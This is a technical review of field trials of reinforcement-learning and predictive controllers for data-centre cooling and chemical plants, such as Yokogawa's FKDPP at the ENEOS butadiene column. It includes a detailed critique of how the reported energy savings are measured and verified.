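Research on learning algorithms for data-centre cooling has moved faster than the evidence from real deployments, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026). Some articles also make it hard to tell simulated results from deployment results. Chauhan reports savings of 15–25% from a simulation and a pilot deployment, but the percentages come from a simulated room of 20 server racks, where the conventional controller kept the supply air at a fixed 22°C. The pilot covered one air handler for "a short duration", and Chauhan gives no separate saving for it.

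*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a more substantial trial, carried out in China in 2024. A controller ran the air-cooling units (fans and chilled-water coils) in two server rooms of a large commercial data centre. In a room with 11 units, it set 22 values, a fan speed and a water-valve opening for each unit, based on about 80 inputs.

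Unlike the Trane controller, this one learned from existing records and did not experiment on the live plant. The danger with offline learning is that a value function can be wildly optimistic about actions missing from the records, and training then pushes the policy towards exactly those actions. A common defence is to keep the policy close to what the old controller did, but a policy that stays too close cannot improve on it. Zhan and colleagues trained their policy π to maximise

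λQ(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)² − L

The first term rewards actions with a high predicted return. (They calculate Q from a compressed version of the readings, but the formula here omits the compression.) The second penalises distance from the recorded action a. The third, L, tests whether the model makes physical sense at the proposed action. One part of the model predicts how the room will change over the next step, and another predicts the same change backwards in time, so the two predictions should cancel. If they don't, the model is probably unreliable there, and L penalises the action. λ sets the weight of the predicted return relative to the two penalties.

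The conventional controller was a PID loop on each unit. The data centre's operator let Zhan and colleagues take over first four units in a room, then six, then all of them, and their controller ran for more than 2,000 hours. The ratio of the cooling units' energy use to the servers' fell by 14–21%, and temperatures stayed within the limits throughout.

The lower end of that range is better supported than the upper end. In the main comparison, the PID baseline covers 6.5 hours on 5 May and 7.5 hours on 6 May. The learned controller ran at the same times of day on 7, 8 and 9 May, with similar server loads, and the ratio was 14–18% lower. The 20% and 21% figures come from runs of one to two and a half days in October and November, nights included, and one can reproduce them only by comparing those runs with the May baseline. Other things could have changed in the intervening half-year, such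 as the temperature of the chilled water reaching the room.

Zhan and colleagues also ran a longer comparison in one of the rooms. The learned controller ran four units from 17 June to 1 July, and the PID loops ran them from 2 to 16 July. The ratio was lower under the learned controller at every level of server load, and the gap grew as the load rose. Two weeks with each controller is a much better test than an afternoon. But because the controllers were switched only once, anything else that changed in early July would look like an effect of the controller. The Trane trials mostly avoid this problem by alternating controllers daily.

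In one of the rooms, the cooling units drew about 24 kW under PID and 20 kW under the learned controller, while the servers drew about 550 kW. The saving is real money over a year, but it is less than 1% of the server load. Most of it seems to come from slower fans. Fan power rises with roughly the cube of speed, so running a fan 10% slower cuts its power by about 27%. To make up for the weaker airflow, the controller opened the water valves slightly more, which increases the load on the chillers and pumps elsewhere in the building. Zhan and colleagues expect the extra energy to be marginal, and their reward includes a small penalty for it, but the ratio does not count it. They therefore overstate the result when they call it a 14–21% saving for the data centre's cooling system, because the figure covers only the air-cooling units.

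Zhan and colleagues could run ablations because they built a separate test room with 22 servers and one cooling unit. In six-hour runs there, the controller saved clearly less energy without the time-reversal check, and two rival learning methods let the air in front of the servers get too warm. A small test room is a sensible answer to the problem that stopped Luo and colleagues, although six hours with one unit is a much smaller test than a season with eleven. Global Data Solutions, which employs some of the co-authors, paid for part of the work.

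Meta trained its controller in a simulator because it considers experiments on a live data centre too risky. Meta (2022) describes building a digital copy of the cooling system to test control methods on. Its data centres cool servers with outside air, which they mist with water when it is too hot or dry. The learned controller sets only the amount of air. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes the training, which starts from a real recorded state, tries many airflow setpoints in the simulator, and teaches the policy to imitate those with the best results. The simulator can also produce conditions the site has never met, such as an extreme heatwave. Training in a simulator avoids the problem of setpoints that never moved, provided the simulator predicts their effects correctly.

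Meta began a pilot in one data-centre region in 2021, with the policy directly setting the airflow. Over the next couple of years it reported average savings of 20% in supply-fan energy and 4% in water, with temperatures always within specification. It has not described how it measured these savings. The baseline seems to be the setpoint that the old BMS formula would have chosen. Meta plots the two setpoints together for one week and remarks that a cut in airflow is easy to convert into fan energy, so it may have calculated the 20% rather than metered it. If so, the figure is sensitive to small errors in airflow, because fan power varies with the cube of airflow and a 7% cut in airflow gives a 20% cut in power. By 2024 Meta was extending the method to its other existing data centres, which suggests that its engineers were satisfied.

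In *5 AI Principles for Data Center Efficiency* (2026), Benitez, an engineering director at Equinix, which rents out data-centre space, describes a learned controller that makes small changes to the temperature and humidity of the airflow and repeats those that lower energy use. A gateway blocks any recommendation outside the safe range and reports the refusal to the model. No person has to approve the recommendations. Benitez reports a reduction of 900 MWh a year at a site in Frankfurt and a 10% better annual PUE at one in Singapore.

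It is hard to conclude much from these numbers. The Frankfurt saving equals an average of about 103 kW, but Benitez does not give the site's total, so the percentage saved is unknown. He describes no baseline, test period or comparison with the old controls at either site. The Singapore claim would be large if it refers to PUE itself, since going from 1.50 to 1.35 means cutting the overhead by 30%. Equinix had also recently spent $36 million on more efficient equipment at 79 sites. If Frankfurt and Singapore were among them, which Benitez does not say, some of the improvement may have come from the new equipment.

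## What reinforcement learning has done in chemical plants

A learned controller has run part of a synthetic-rubber plant at Yokkaichi, Japan, for more than four years, far longer than the field trials by Luo and colleagues or Zhan and colleagues. The plant belongs to ENEOS Materials, which was a business unit of the chemical company JSR until April 2022. The controller directly sets how far two valves open, whereas the Trane controller gives other loops setpoints to hold. Most of what is known about it comes from ENEOS Materials and its supplier, Yokogawa, through press releases, interviews and trade magazines.

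### The column at Yokkaichi

The controller runs a distillation column that purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Butadiene boils at nearly the same temperature as the substances it is mixed with, so separating them requires careful heat control. Some of the heat comes from a boiler, and the rest is waste heat from other processes, which is cheap but varies in supply, as Kenji Hasegawa, a Yokogawa vice president, explains in Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence*. Rain or snow can also cool the equipment suddenly.

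The operators had to keep the liquid in the column at a steady level, because swings can spoil the product. They also wanted to use as much waste heat and as little steam as possible. These aims conflict when the supply of waste heat drops, because less liquid boils away and the level starts to rise. Operators can add steam at once to protect the product, or save money by waiting for the waste heat to recover, which risks a swing. An operator with other things to watch will probably keep some extra steam flowing to be safe.

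Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* lists changes in the weather as one reason why PID loops and advanced process control had failed on the two valves. A PID loop links one measurement to one valve, so two loops can work against each other when each valve affects both the level and the heat. Yokogawa (2022) adds that advanced process control handles rapid vaporisation and large changes in the raw material poorly. Neither account describes the earlier attempts, so a specialist in MPC might suspect that a better-designed controller would have worked.

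Operators were therefore adjusting both valves about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article that Yokogawa sponsored. It covers a talk that Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, gave at Yokogawa's 2026 user conference. Sakura said his team did not want to replace PID or advanced control where they worked well, and looked for a process that still needed frequent manual action.

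### How the algorithm learns

Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed the algorithm, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), in 2018. The original paper, *Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming for Vinyl Acetate Monomer Plant Model Control* (2018), applies it to a simulated plant that makes vinyl acetate, an ingredient of glues and paints. Omata, Ootakara and colleagues, from Yokogawa, several chemical companies and Japanese universities, had built a detailed simulation of such a plant. The simulation responds realistically to an operator's actions.

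"Dynamic policy programming" is a way of keeping each change to the policy small. An algorithm could simply switch to whichever action has the highest estimated return after each batch of data. But estimates from a small batch are noisy, and the policy may then lurch from one extreme to the other. Dynamic policy programming instead looks for the new policy that maximises

Σ π(a|s) Q(s, a) − (1/η) × KL(π, π_old)

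Here π(a|s) is the probability of taking action a in state s, and the sum runs over the possible actions. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ, which is zero when they are identical. The smaller the number η, the more it costs to depart from the old policy. The solution has a simple form:

π_new(a|s) ∝ π_old(a|s) × exp(η Q(s, a))

(The full method also counts the penalty at future steps, which this version leaves out.)

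For example, a policy might choose between opening a valve slightly and closing it slightly, starting at 50% for each. If the estimated return from the first batch of data is one unit higher for opening, then with η = 1 the probability of opening rises to 73%. It rises to 88% if the second batch agrees, or goes back to 50% if the second batch gives the opposite result. In the second case, a policy that followed only the latest estimate would have swung from always opening to always closing. Errors in different batches therefore tend to cancel under the gradual updates, which helps when there are few batches.

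The kernels supply the estimate of Q. A kernel is a formula for the similarity of two states, close to 1 when they are alike and close to 0 when they are not. The estimate for a new state is a weighted sum of its similarities to states that the algorithm has already seen:

Q(s, a) = w₁(a) k(s, s₁) + w₂(a) k(s, s₂) + …

If opening a valve worked well with the level at 48%, the estimate for 49% rises too, without a separate trial. An ordinary regression finds the weights, usually with much less data than it takes to train a large neural network. But in a state unlike anything in the training data, all the similarities are close to zero and the estimate is almost uninformative. The policy can therefore learn about rainstorms and drops in waste heat only if the simulator produces them. *Cautious Policy Programming* (2021), a later paper on the same way of limiting updates, cites a 2017 version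 of the kernel method for robots, another field where trials are expensive.

"Factorial" refers to splitting the action by valve. If each of ten valves has five possible moves, there are 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, combinations. A factorial policy chooses each valve's move separately, so it has only 50 options to evaluate, but this may make it harder to learn moves that work only in combination. For the two valves at Yokkaichi, splitting reduces 25 combinations to 10 options, which is hardly necessary. It matters more for controlling a whole plant, the subject of *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process* (2020). That paper introduces a successor algorithm that approximates the kernels faster, because the number of samples and the computing time grow quickly with plant size. This algorithm, too, is tested on a simulator.

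Hasegawa says the algorithm typically needs about 30 learning trials, far fewer than the thousands that many RL methods need. The trials take place on a simulator, so the small number mainly saves time. Somebody still has to build the simulator, although Hasegawa points out that a plant may already have one for training or analysis that engineers can adapt. Most commercial buildings don't have one.

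### From the simulator to the valves

Before trying FKDPP in a real plant, Yokogawa tested it in 2019 on a training rig with three connected water tanks. The algorithm had to control the level in the lowest tank while a device disturbed the flow at random. Work at Yokkaichi began in August 2020 with a subsidy from Japan's industry ministry, and the first long run ended 18 months later.

The team built a simulation of the column on OmegaLand, a simulator sold by a Yokogawa subsidiary, and trained the policy on it. Engineers then ran the policy on past records to see whether it was stable and what it would have done when problems occurred. They repeated the check on live data and asked veteran operators whether they were satisfied with the policy's instructions. Sakura said that if the policy's behaviour was hard to explain, or its energy benefit unclear, the team went back to training.

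In the six-month advisory stage that followed, operators reviewed each recommended valve position and typed it into the DCS if they accepted it. Google's operators had found this kind of task a burden, but the Yokkaichi staff were already changing the valves every 15 minutes, so it probably added little work. The advisory stage also produced better evidence than shadow mode would have, although operators could reject recommendations they disliked.

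The controller moved the valves itself only after that. Written rules limited what it could do, the DCS kept its alarms and interlocks (which block an action unless certain conditions hold), and operators could stop the controller and return to normal operation. The companies had also planned what to do if the AI system malfunctioned.

In Hydrocarbon Processing's *Digital Feature*, Hiroshi Tanoguchi, another Yokogawa vice president, says the company also verified the policy using Japanese government guidelines on AI reliability. According to Yokogawa's customer story, Keiichiro Kobuchi, who proposed the project at Yokogawa, and Masutani of ENEOS Materials had served together on the committee that wrote such guidelines for the industry ministry. The check was therefore not an outside review, though their expertise may well have made it more thorough.

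### Thirty-five days, then four years

The first closed-loop run lasted 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. ENEOS Materials had asked for at least 30 days before a scheduled maintenance shutdown, and the run ended when the shutdown came. Sakura reported that nobody had to take over manually and that the column made no off-specification product, although some operators phoned a manager to ask whether they could stop the controller.

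The run is good evidence that the controller could hold the column steady in winter, but weaker evidence that it improved quality. Hasegawa writes that the column had already made acceptable product most of the time, with occasional brief upsets, and that quality during the run matched average periods of normal operation. If upsets had occurred at random about once a month, the operators would have had roughly a 30% chance of going 35 days without one.

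The controller resumed operating in April 2022, after the shutdown, and ran for most of the following year. Outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C over the seasons and the composition of the raw material changed from day to day. ENEOS Materials formally adopted the controller in March 2023. Yokogawa called this the world's first adoption of RL for direct control of a plant, based on a market-research firm's search of public sources.

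It is unclear whether the same controller ran before and after the shutdown. Yokogawa said in 2023 that it did, and Matsubara of the Nara Institute took this as a sign of robustness. In its customer story, however, Yokogawa describes starting up a more stable "new version" in April 2022, which engineers had revised using data from ENEOS Materials. Perhaps the revision was minor, or the 2023 statement refers to a later, smaller shutdown. If the engineers revised the policy when the plant changed, the episode mostly shows that they could update it successfully, which is useful but less remarkable than a policy that copes with a changed plant without revision.

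The later record is easier to interpret. Sakura said in 2026 that the controller had been in routine use for over four years, through regular shutdowns, and that the model had caused no problems. This account comes from the customer, who could have switched the controller off at any time and would have had little reason to keep one that caused trouble. ENEOS Materials has continued to refine the controller. The current version keeps the level within about 5% of its target, and the staff would like to get within 2%.

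### The 40% cut in steam

Yokogawa claimed an energy saving in its report on the 35-day run but gave no figure. The figure published a year later was 40% less steam and CO₂ than under manual control. According to a footnote, the comparison is with "the amount of steam previously used to maintain the liquid level", which may be only part of what the column uses. If the column used 10 tonnes of steam an hour, 4 of them to hold the level, a 40% cut would save 1.6 tonnes, or 16% of the column's steam. The companies have not given the tonnage, so outsiders cannot work out what share of the column's total steam was saved. Yokogawa's later customer story omits the footnote and claims a 40% reduction in steam usage.

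Yokogawa calculated the 40% figure for CO₂ from the steam figure, so if the steam figure is wrong, the CO₂ figure is wrong too.

The companies also do not explain how they estimated what manual control would have used. The supply of waste heat matters most, because if other parts of the plant gave off more heat in 2022 than before, the column would have needed less steam under either form of control. Weather, production rate and raw material could also shift the result. Alternating the controller with manual operation, as Luo and colleagues alternated theirs with the Trane rules, would have accounted for much of this variation, though managers might reasonably refuse to do so on a column where a mistake spoils the product.

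A substantial saving is still plausible. A program that adjusts both valves together without fatigue can keep less steam in reserve than a person who returns every 15 minutes, though that is an advantage of automation in general. The scientific papers that Yokogawa cites in its 2022 announcement provide no evidence of the size of the saving, because they cover the simulated vinyl acetate plant and predate the trial.

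### Gas processing and later products

The largest installation since then is at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where Yokogawa (2025) reports that several FKDPP controllers now work together to run acid gas removal. The plant washes hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide out of raw natural gas with a solution of amines, chemicals that bind to acidic gases. It then heats the solution with steam to drive off the gases and reuses the solution. Circulating less solution saves steam and electricity, but circulating too little leaves acid gas in the product, so the operators face a similar choice to the one at Yokkaichi.

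Yokogawa again trained the controllers on a simulator, then introduced them section by section in three phases until they ran the core of the process. It reported initial results of a 10–15% cut in amine and steam use, about 5% less electricity, and much less manual intervention. Yokogawa said a detailed evaluation was still under way, and it did not state the baseline or the length of the comparison. Fadhili shows that a second owner, with a bigger and more hazardous process, let the algorithm act directly. Because the controllers there were trained on their own simulator, the project is not evidence that a trained policy can move between plants.

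Yokogawa has also used FKDPP in its own semiconductor factory. Tanoguchi says the company had trouble defining a measure of energy saving, because electricity use varies with temperature and with how busy the factory is. It used a separate data-analysis program to work out a measure for each heater and cooler, then gave these measures to the RL controller as its goal. He does not say how much energy this saved.

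In February 2023 Yokogawa began selling FKDPP on small industrial computers, for simpler equipment. It then made AI functions standard in a new version of its main DCS, which went on sale on 19 November 2026, according to its announcement, *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026). The learned policy now runs in the same field controller as the ordinary loops, and operators follow it on their usual screens, according to Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), a French article that software wrote and published without human review. Yokogawa has installed more than 30,000 CENTUM systems since 1975, but that is only the possible market for the AI functions, because a plant that buys the new version still has to train a policy and decide to switch it on.

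Refineries are another target. PTQ's *REFINING INDIA 2025* (2025) likens FKDPP to "an experienced process engineer who never sleeps", constantly learning and adjusting, but that doesn't fit the Yokkaichi case very well. There, the policy learned on a simulator, engineers released revised versions after studying how it behaved, and the staff planned to return to the current version if the next one failed. A policy that changes only when somebody replaces it is easier to check than one that keeps learning on the plant, which is probably part of why the staff accept it. However, someone has to notice when the policy has gone out of date.

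### Other systems sold as AI control

Most AI in industrial plants does not control anything. Hiroaki Kanokogi of Yokogawa calls the vast majority of it "problem analysis AI" in Hydrocarbon Processing's *Online Exclusive Technical Q&A* (2022). Honeywell's planned system for the Dangote refinery in Nigeria, for instance, will identify production constraints and support decisions, according to Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations*.

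The same article describes a system more similar to the ENEOS controller. The German chemical company Evonik fitted models to more than a million simulations of its processes, and a dashboard now uses the models to recommend operating conditions for a column that separates 1-butene, a hydrocarbon similar to butadiene. Operators review the recommendations before they change anything, and nothing in the description suggests that the system uses RL.

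Software can also control a plant directly without RL. At a Nippon Steel cement plant in Muroran, Japan, software from the engineering company ABB runs the kiln automatically more than 90% of the time. CemNet's *Nippon Steel plant boosts efficiency with ABB automation* describes the software as MPC combined with artificial intelligence but does not explain what the AI does.

| Plant | Method | Who acts | Reported result |
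|---|---|---|---|
| ENEOS Materials, butadiene column | RL | Controller | 40% less steam for holding the level |
| Aramco, acid gas removal | RL | Several controllers | 10–15% less amine and steam (initial) |
| Evonik, 1-butene column | Models fitted to simulations | Operators | 6% less steam a day on average |
| Nippon Steel, cement kiln | MPC with unspecified AI | Controller | 2.2% less heat per tonne |

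The two RL projects report the largest savings, but the figures in the table aren't comparable enough to rank the methods. ENEOS's 40% at Yokkaichi covers the steam for one task and is measured against moving the valves by hand, while Evonik's 6% covers the column's daily steam use. Outsiders have more information for judging Evonik's figure because its researchers published their method and result in *Chemical Engineering & Technology*, although they only compared steam use before and after the dashboard arrived in late 2024.

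## Whether the reported energy savings are real

An energy saving is the difference between what a plant used under one controller and what it would have used in the same hour under another. A meter records the first quantity, but nobody can measure the second, so every saving reported so far depends on an estimate of it, called the baseline. Measurement and verification (M&V) is the work of estimating baselines and savings.

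The baseline estimate has to be accurate because savings are small compared with the ordinary variation in energy use. A building may need twice as much cooling in a hot week as in a mild one, while a good controller might save 10%. If the baseline is 5% too high, a true saving of 5% looks like nearly 10%, and a controller that does nothing appears to save about 5%.

### Before and after

The simplest way to estimate savings is to subtract this year's energy use from last year's, but this counts any difference in weather, occupancy or production between the two years as part of the saving. Google's figure of about 30% for its autonomous data-centre controller and Evonik's 6% both have this weakness.

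Repairs cause a bias that weather correction can't remove. Engineers who install a learned controller have to connect it to the plant's sensors and valves, and they are likely to find some that don't work. Suppose they free a stuck valve, which saves 6%, and the controller then saves another 4%. A before-and-after comparison would attribute the full 10% to the controller, although the repair alone would have saved most of it. This is why Henze and colleagues want the repairs done first.

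### Simulated baselines

Researchers can instead run the new controller in the real building and the old one in a computer model of it, under the same weather. This removes the weather difference but adds the model's error. *Field demonstration of predictive heating control for an all-electric house* (Pergantis, Priyadarshan and colleagues, 2024) reports that even the best building models often mispredict energy use by 15% or more, about the size of the saving researchers hope to detect. Among the reviewed home trials that controlled the whole building, the average cost saving was 15% with a measured baseline and 26% with a simulated one. There were only 12 studies in all, so the gap could partly reflect differences between the houses.

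Khabbazi and colleagues found the same pattern in a much larger set of trials, though still with too few simulated baselines for a statistical test. They suspect unconscious bias as well as model error. The model has to be tuned by hand, and a researcher under pressure to publish may stop tuning once it shows the old controller using enough energy to make the savings look large.

### Regression baselines

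A regression baseline uses the building's own records. Gondian and Thiery (2026), in *Validation of methods to estimate the uncertainty of buildings energy savings*, describe the version known as Option C of the International Performance Measurement and Verification Protocol (IPMVP), which works from the meter for the whole building. An analyst fits a formula f that predicts each day's energy from outside conditions X, using perhaps a year of data from before the change. The analyst then applies the formula to the days after the change and adds up the differences from the metered energy E:

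saving = Σ [f(X) − E]

For a building that needs cooling, f can be as simple as

f(T) = b + c × max(0, T − T₀)

Here T is the day's average outdoor temperature, T₀ is the temperature at which cooling starts, b is the energy the building uses regardless of weather, and c is the extra energy for each degree above T₀. If b is 5,000 kWh, c is 300 kWh per degree and T₀ is 20°C, the formula predicts 7,400 kWh for a day that averages 28°C. If the meter shows 6,900 kWh, the estimated saving is 500 kWh, or 6.8%.

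This method corrects for weather without a return to the old controller, but it doesn't correct for anything missing from the formula. As in a before-and-after comparison, a new restaurant in the building hides a saving, and a repaired valve inflates one. If the chiller plant uses a third of the building's energy, a 10% saving there is only 3.3% at the whole-building meter, so a separate meter on the plant measures the saving much better.

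Gondian and Thiery describe earlier tests of such formulas on 537 commercial buildings that had no retrofit between the two periods, so the correct saving was about zero. The formulas tended to predict slightly more energy use than was measured, which an analyst would have reported as a small saving. The researchers could not tell whether the formulas were biased or the buildings had become a little more efficient.

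### Alternating and randomised days

Switching between the two controllers avoids many of these problems. Luo and colleagues, for example, alternated them daily, so a valve repaired before the trial would have helped both equally.

The weakness of this design is that concrete walls and floors store heat, so one day's control affects the next day's energy use. Suppose a building needs 1,000 kWh of heat a day under either controller. The learned controller lets the rooms cool at night and draws 50 kWh out of the concrete, and the conventional controller has to put that heat back the next day. The meter shows 950 kWh for the learned controller and 1,050 kWh for the conventional one, an apparent saving of almost 10% when the true saving is zero.

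Khabbazi and colleagues think these carry-over effects last a few days at most. The effects hardly matter when one controller runs for a month, but with daily switching they recur at every handover. Luo and colleagues dropped the two hours after each switch and sorted the remaining hours by cooling load. The sorting probably helps more, because a building that needs extra cooling after a warm day moves into a different load bin. Switching weekly would also reduce carry-over, but the test would take far longer to cover the same range of weather.

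Strict alternation can also coincide with another two-day pattern, such as a process that runs every second day. Choosing the controller at random avoids this and makes the result easier to test. An experimenter could group the days into pairs and toss a coin to decide which day of each pair the learned controller runs. If the choice of controller made no difference, the learned one would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of using less energy in all ten of ten pairs. This calculation needs no model of the building, but it assumes that little carries over from one day to the next. None of the plant trials described so far seems to have used random assignment.

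### Lower comfort and neighbouring rooms

Even a perfect energy comparison can mislead if the two controllers maintain different conditions. When it is 1°C outside, lowering a house from 21°C to 20°C cuts its heat loss by 5% without any improvement in control. *Quantitative Methods for Comparing Different HVAC Control Schemes* (2012) therefore proposes comparing controllers on both energy and comfort, with significance tests for each.

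A controller can save energy by letting a data centre's server hall run warmer or a chemical plant's product become less pure. Most of the plant trials checked that readings stayed within limits, but a controller can stay within a limit and still run much closer to it than the old one did. The saving may still be legitimate, but if the limit is the only real requirement, an operator could have saved much of the same energy by changing one setpoint.

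Tests in part of a building have a related problem, which Khabbazi and Kircher (2026), in *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, work out mathematically. When a controller lets one room get cooler, heat flows in from the rooms next door, and their heaters work harder. If energy prices are the same in every room and change slowly, then for one controlled zone beside one uncontrolled zone

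overstatement ÷ true saving = α₁₂ ÷ α₁₀

where α₁₂ measures how readily heat flows between the two zones and α₁₀ how readily it flows between the controlled zone and the outdoors. An interior room has no contact with the outdoors, so α₁₀ is zero and the whole apparent saving is false.

The simulated example is a small heated building during five very cold days in Indiana, with an optimising controller in a quarter of the floor area.

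| Part of the building | Cost under the old controller | Cost with the new controller in one quarter | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled quarter | $10.17 | $8.34 | $1.83 (18%) |
| The other three-quarters | $30.49 | $31.70 | −$1.21 (−4%) |
| Whole building | $40.66 | $40.04 | $0.62 (1.5%) |

A researcher who metered only the controlled quarter would report 18%. Nearly all of the remaining $0.62 comes from a cooler room, because when prices change slowly, the true saving in this model is proportional to how far the controller lowers the temperature. Real controllers can also make the equipment run more efficiently, which the model leaves out.

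Khabbazi and Kircher considered 80 papers on commercial buildings. In 46 of them, the controller did not run the whole building, and none of those 46 explicitly accounted for heat from neighbouring rooms.

### What remains of the published savings

Khabbazi and colleagues searched for every peer-reviewed field trial of MPC or RL for heating, ventilation and air conditioning, and found 104 papers describing 206 tests, 52 in homes and 154 in commercial buildings. They treated a test as reliable if it had a measured baseline, lasted at least seven days, and covered either a whole building of at least 100 m² or more than 1,000 m² of part of a building. The whole buildings they excluded for being too small were mostly test chambers.

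| Reason for exclusion | Tests removed | Tests left |
|---|---|---|
| (All tests) | | 206 |
| Simulated baseline | 54 | 152 |
| Small part of a building, or a very small building | 70 | 82 |
| Less than seven days | 13 | 69 |
| Incomplete description | 16 | 53 |

The 53 remaining tests come from 30 papers, so 71% of the papers used methods that might mislead. In the remaining tests, the average cost saving was 16% in homes and 13% in commercial buildings. The averages for energy were higher, at 22% and 15%. All of them give more weight to longer tests:

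average = Σ (saving × days) ÷ Σ days

The excluded tests generally reported larger savings. Among commercial tests with measured baselines, those in part of a building saved 27% of energy on average and whole-building tests saved 13%, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.004). In homes, tests shorter than a week showed average cost savings of 57%, against 22% for longer ones. Some of these differences could be real. Researchers may, for instance, pick a single room because it is badly run and so has more to save. But heat from adjacent spaces and from the walls would also make savings look larger than they were, so the lower averages are the better guide.

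Passing the three filters is a fairly low standard. A measured baseline can still be a before-and-after comparison, and a paper can pass even if comfort fell or engineers repaired the building first. Only 9% of all the papers gave a confidence interval for the saving. Individual results range from −0.4% to 60.4% for energy, so 13% or 15% is a poor prediction for any particular building. Trials that saved nothing may also be less likely to be published.

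The averages pool MPC with RL, and RL accounts for only 23 of the 206 tests. The list of trials in the review's appendix makes it possible to separate them. None of the three RL papers on homes describes a test longer than five days, so none passes. (The trial that Mulayim and colleagues ran in an Indiana house is not on the list.) Most of the commercial RL tests took place in single rooms or test chambers. Four papers seem to pass all the filters:

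| Building | Days | Energy saving |
|---|---|---|
| Three-storey school in Granada, Spain (RL and MPC) | 43 | 33% |
| Single-level office building in Pittsburgh | 78 | 16.7% |
| Three-storey mixed-use building in Nashville | 365 | 13.1–14.3% |
| Luo and colleagues' two sites | 90 | 9–13% |

All four cases report energy savings, not cost savings. The review's headline cost savings of 16% and 13% therefore appear to come entirely from MPC, and citing them as RL results is a mistake. Weighting the midpoint of each range by days gives an average RL energy saving of about 15%, or 14% without the school, where the researchers used both methods. Nearly two-thirds of the days come from one building in Nashville, so this average does little more than summarize the four cases. It does suggest that RL's savings are of the same order as MPC's when researchers measure both in the same way.

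Good measurement is rare because it is expensive, as one of the 13 papers that discuss costs shows. Ham and colleagues spent $975 on the hardware for an MPC system in a small commercial building in New York, and $7,330 on instruments to measure its effect. An ordinary owner would have trouble justifying that expense, though a researcher can. Labour is usually the larger cost. Pergantis and colleagues needed 190 engineer-days to get MPC running in one house, 40 of which they would have to repeat at every new house.

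### How long it takes to measure a saving

Even without any bias, day-to-day variation limits how precisely anyone can know a saving. ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers, publishes a widely used formula for this in its Guideline 14. Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Valves*, use the formula to plan a trial of a learned hotel controller, which so far has run only in shadow mode. With slightly simpler symbols than theirs, it is

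U = (t × 1.26 × CV ÷ F) × √[(n ÷ n′) × (1 + 2 ÷ n) ÷ m]

n′ = n × (1 − ρ) ÷ (1 + ρ)

The symbols mean the following:

- U is the uncertainty as a fraction of the saving. If U is 0.5, a measured saving of 10% could be anything from 5% to 15%.
- t sets the level of confidence. It is about 1 for 68% confidence and 1.96 for 95%.
- 1.26 is a constant that comes from replacing an exact matrix calculation with a simple approximation.
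- CV is the typical size of the baseline formula's daily error, divided by the average daily energy. (Its full name is CV(RMSE), the coefficient of variation of the root mean squared error.)
- F is the saving as a fraction of the baseline energy.
- n is the number of days used to fit the baseline, and m is the number of days measured afterwards.
- ρ is the autocorrelation, meaning the correlation between one day's error and the next day's.
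- n′ is the number of independent days that would carry as much information as the n actual days.

Autocorrelation in the baseline's errors matters a great deal. If a conference fills a hotel for a week, the baseline will be too low on all seven days, and an analyst can learn little more from those seven errors than from one of them.

Ali and colleagues use a CV of 8.6%, 365 baseline days and an autocorrelation of 0.70. That makes n′ equal to 365 × 0.3 ÷ 1.7, or about 64, so a year of data is worth only 64 independent days. Solving the formula for m, with a 10% saving, U of 0.5 and 68% confidence, gives

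m = (1 × 1.26 × 0.086 ÷ (0.10 × 0.5))² × 5.67 × 1.005 ≈ 26.8 days

This agrees with their estimate of about four weeks. For a 5% saving, 107 days are needed, which is consistent with their estimate of four months. Without autocorrelation, five days would be enough for the 10% saving.

Most readers would expect 95% confidence, though, and that takes nearly four times as long:

| True saving | Days at 68% confidence | Days at 95% confidence |
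|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7 | 26 |
| 10% | 27 | 103 |
| 5% | 107 | 411 |
| 2% | 669 | 2,570 |

The number of days required rises with the square of the precision, so halving the saving quadruples the time. Showing only that a saving is above zero takes a quarter of the time in the table, because U can then be as large as 1. At 95% confidence, that is about 26 days for a 10% saving and 103 days for a 5% saving.

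Ali and colleagues' formula has 2 ÷ n where the original, according to Gondian and Thiery, has 2 ÷ n′. Correcting this makes little difference, changing 27 days to 27.4 and 107 days to 110. The choice of CV matters much more. The hotel's baseline had a CV of between 8.6% and 13.1% on data from seven to eleven months after fitting, and the calculation uses the lowest value. At 13.1%, detecting a 10% saving takes 62 days at 68% confidence and about 240 days at 95%.

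Many baselines are worse than that. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL, 2019) suggests accepting a baseline formula if its CV is below 25% and it explains at least about 70% of the variation in energy use. With a CV of 25% and the hotel's autocorrelation, detecting a 10% saving would take about 226 days at 68% confidence and more than two years at 95%. A baseline can therefore meet this reasonable standard and still be of little use for judging a learned controller within a season.

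The formula may also be too optimistic. Touzani and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation of methods to assess the uncertainty in estimated energy savings*, tested it and another method on data from 69 commercial buildings and found that both tend to understate the uncertainty. Gondian and Thiery report that the best method's 95% intervals in that study contained the true yearly energy use only 71% of the time. Hourly data made the problem worse, because errors an hour apart are more alike than errors a day apart.

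Gondian and Thiery point out that some of those buildings may have changed between the two periods, which would make a sound method look bad. To rule this out, they simulated 3,000 French homes over six years of real weather, with nothing else changing. Their Bayesian method, which also accounts for uncertainty in the fitted temperatures where heating and cooling begin, gave consistent intervals. That is encouraging for the statistics, but the simulation left out the changes that happen in real buildings.

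### A baseline tested on a hotel

Ali and colleagues fitted their baseline to a 545-room hotel, using only days when the ordinary building management system (BMS) controlled the building. They then checked it on 46 later days when the BMS was still in control. Because no learned controller was acting, the correct saving was zero. The predicted total differed from the metered total by 0.07%.

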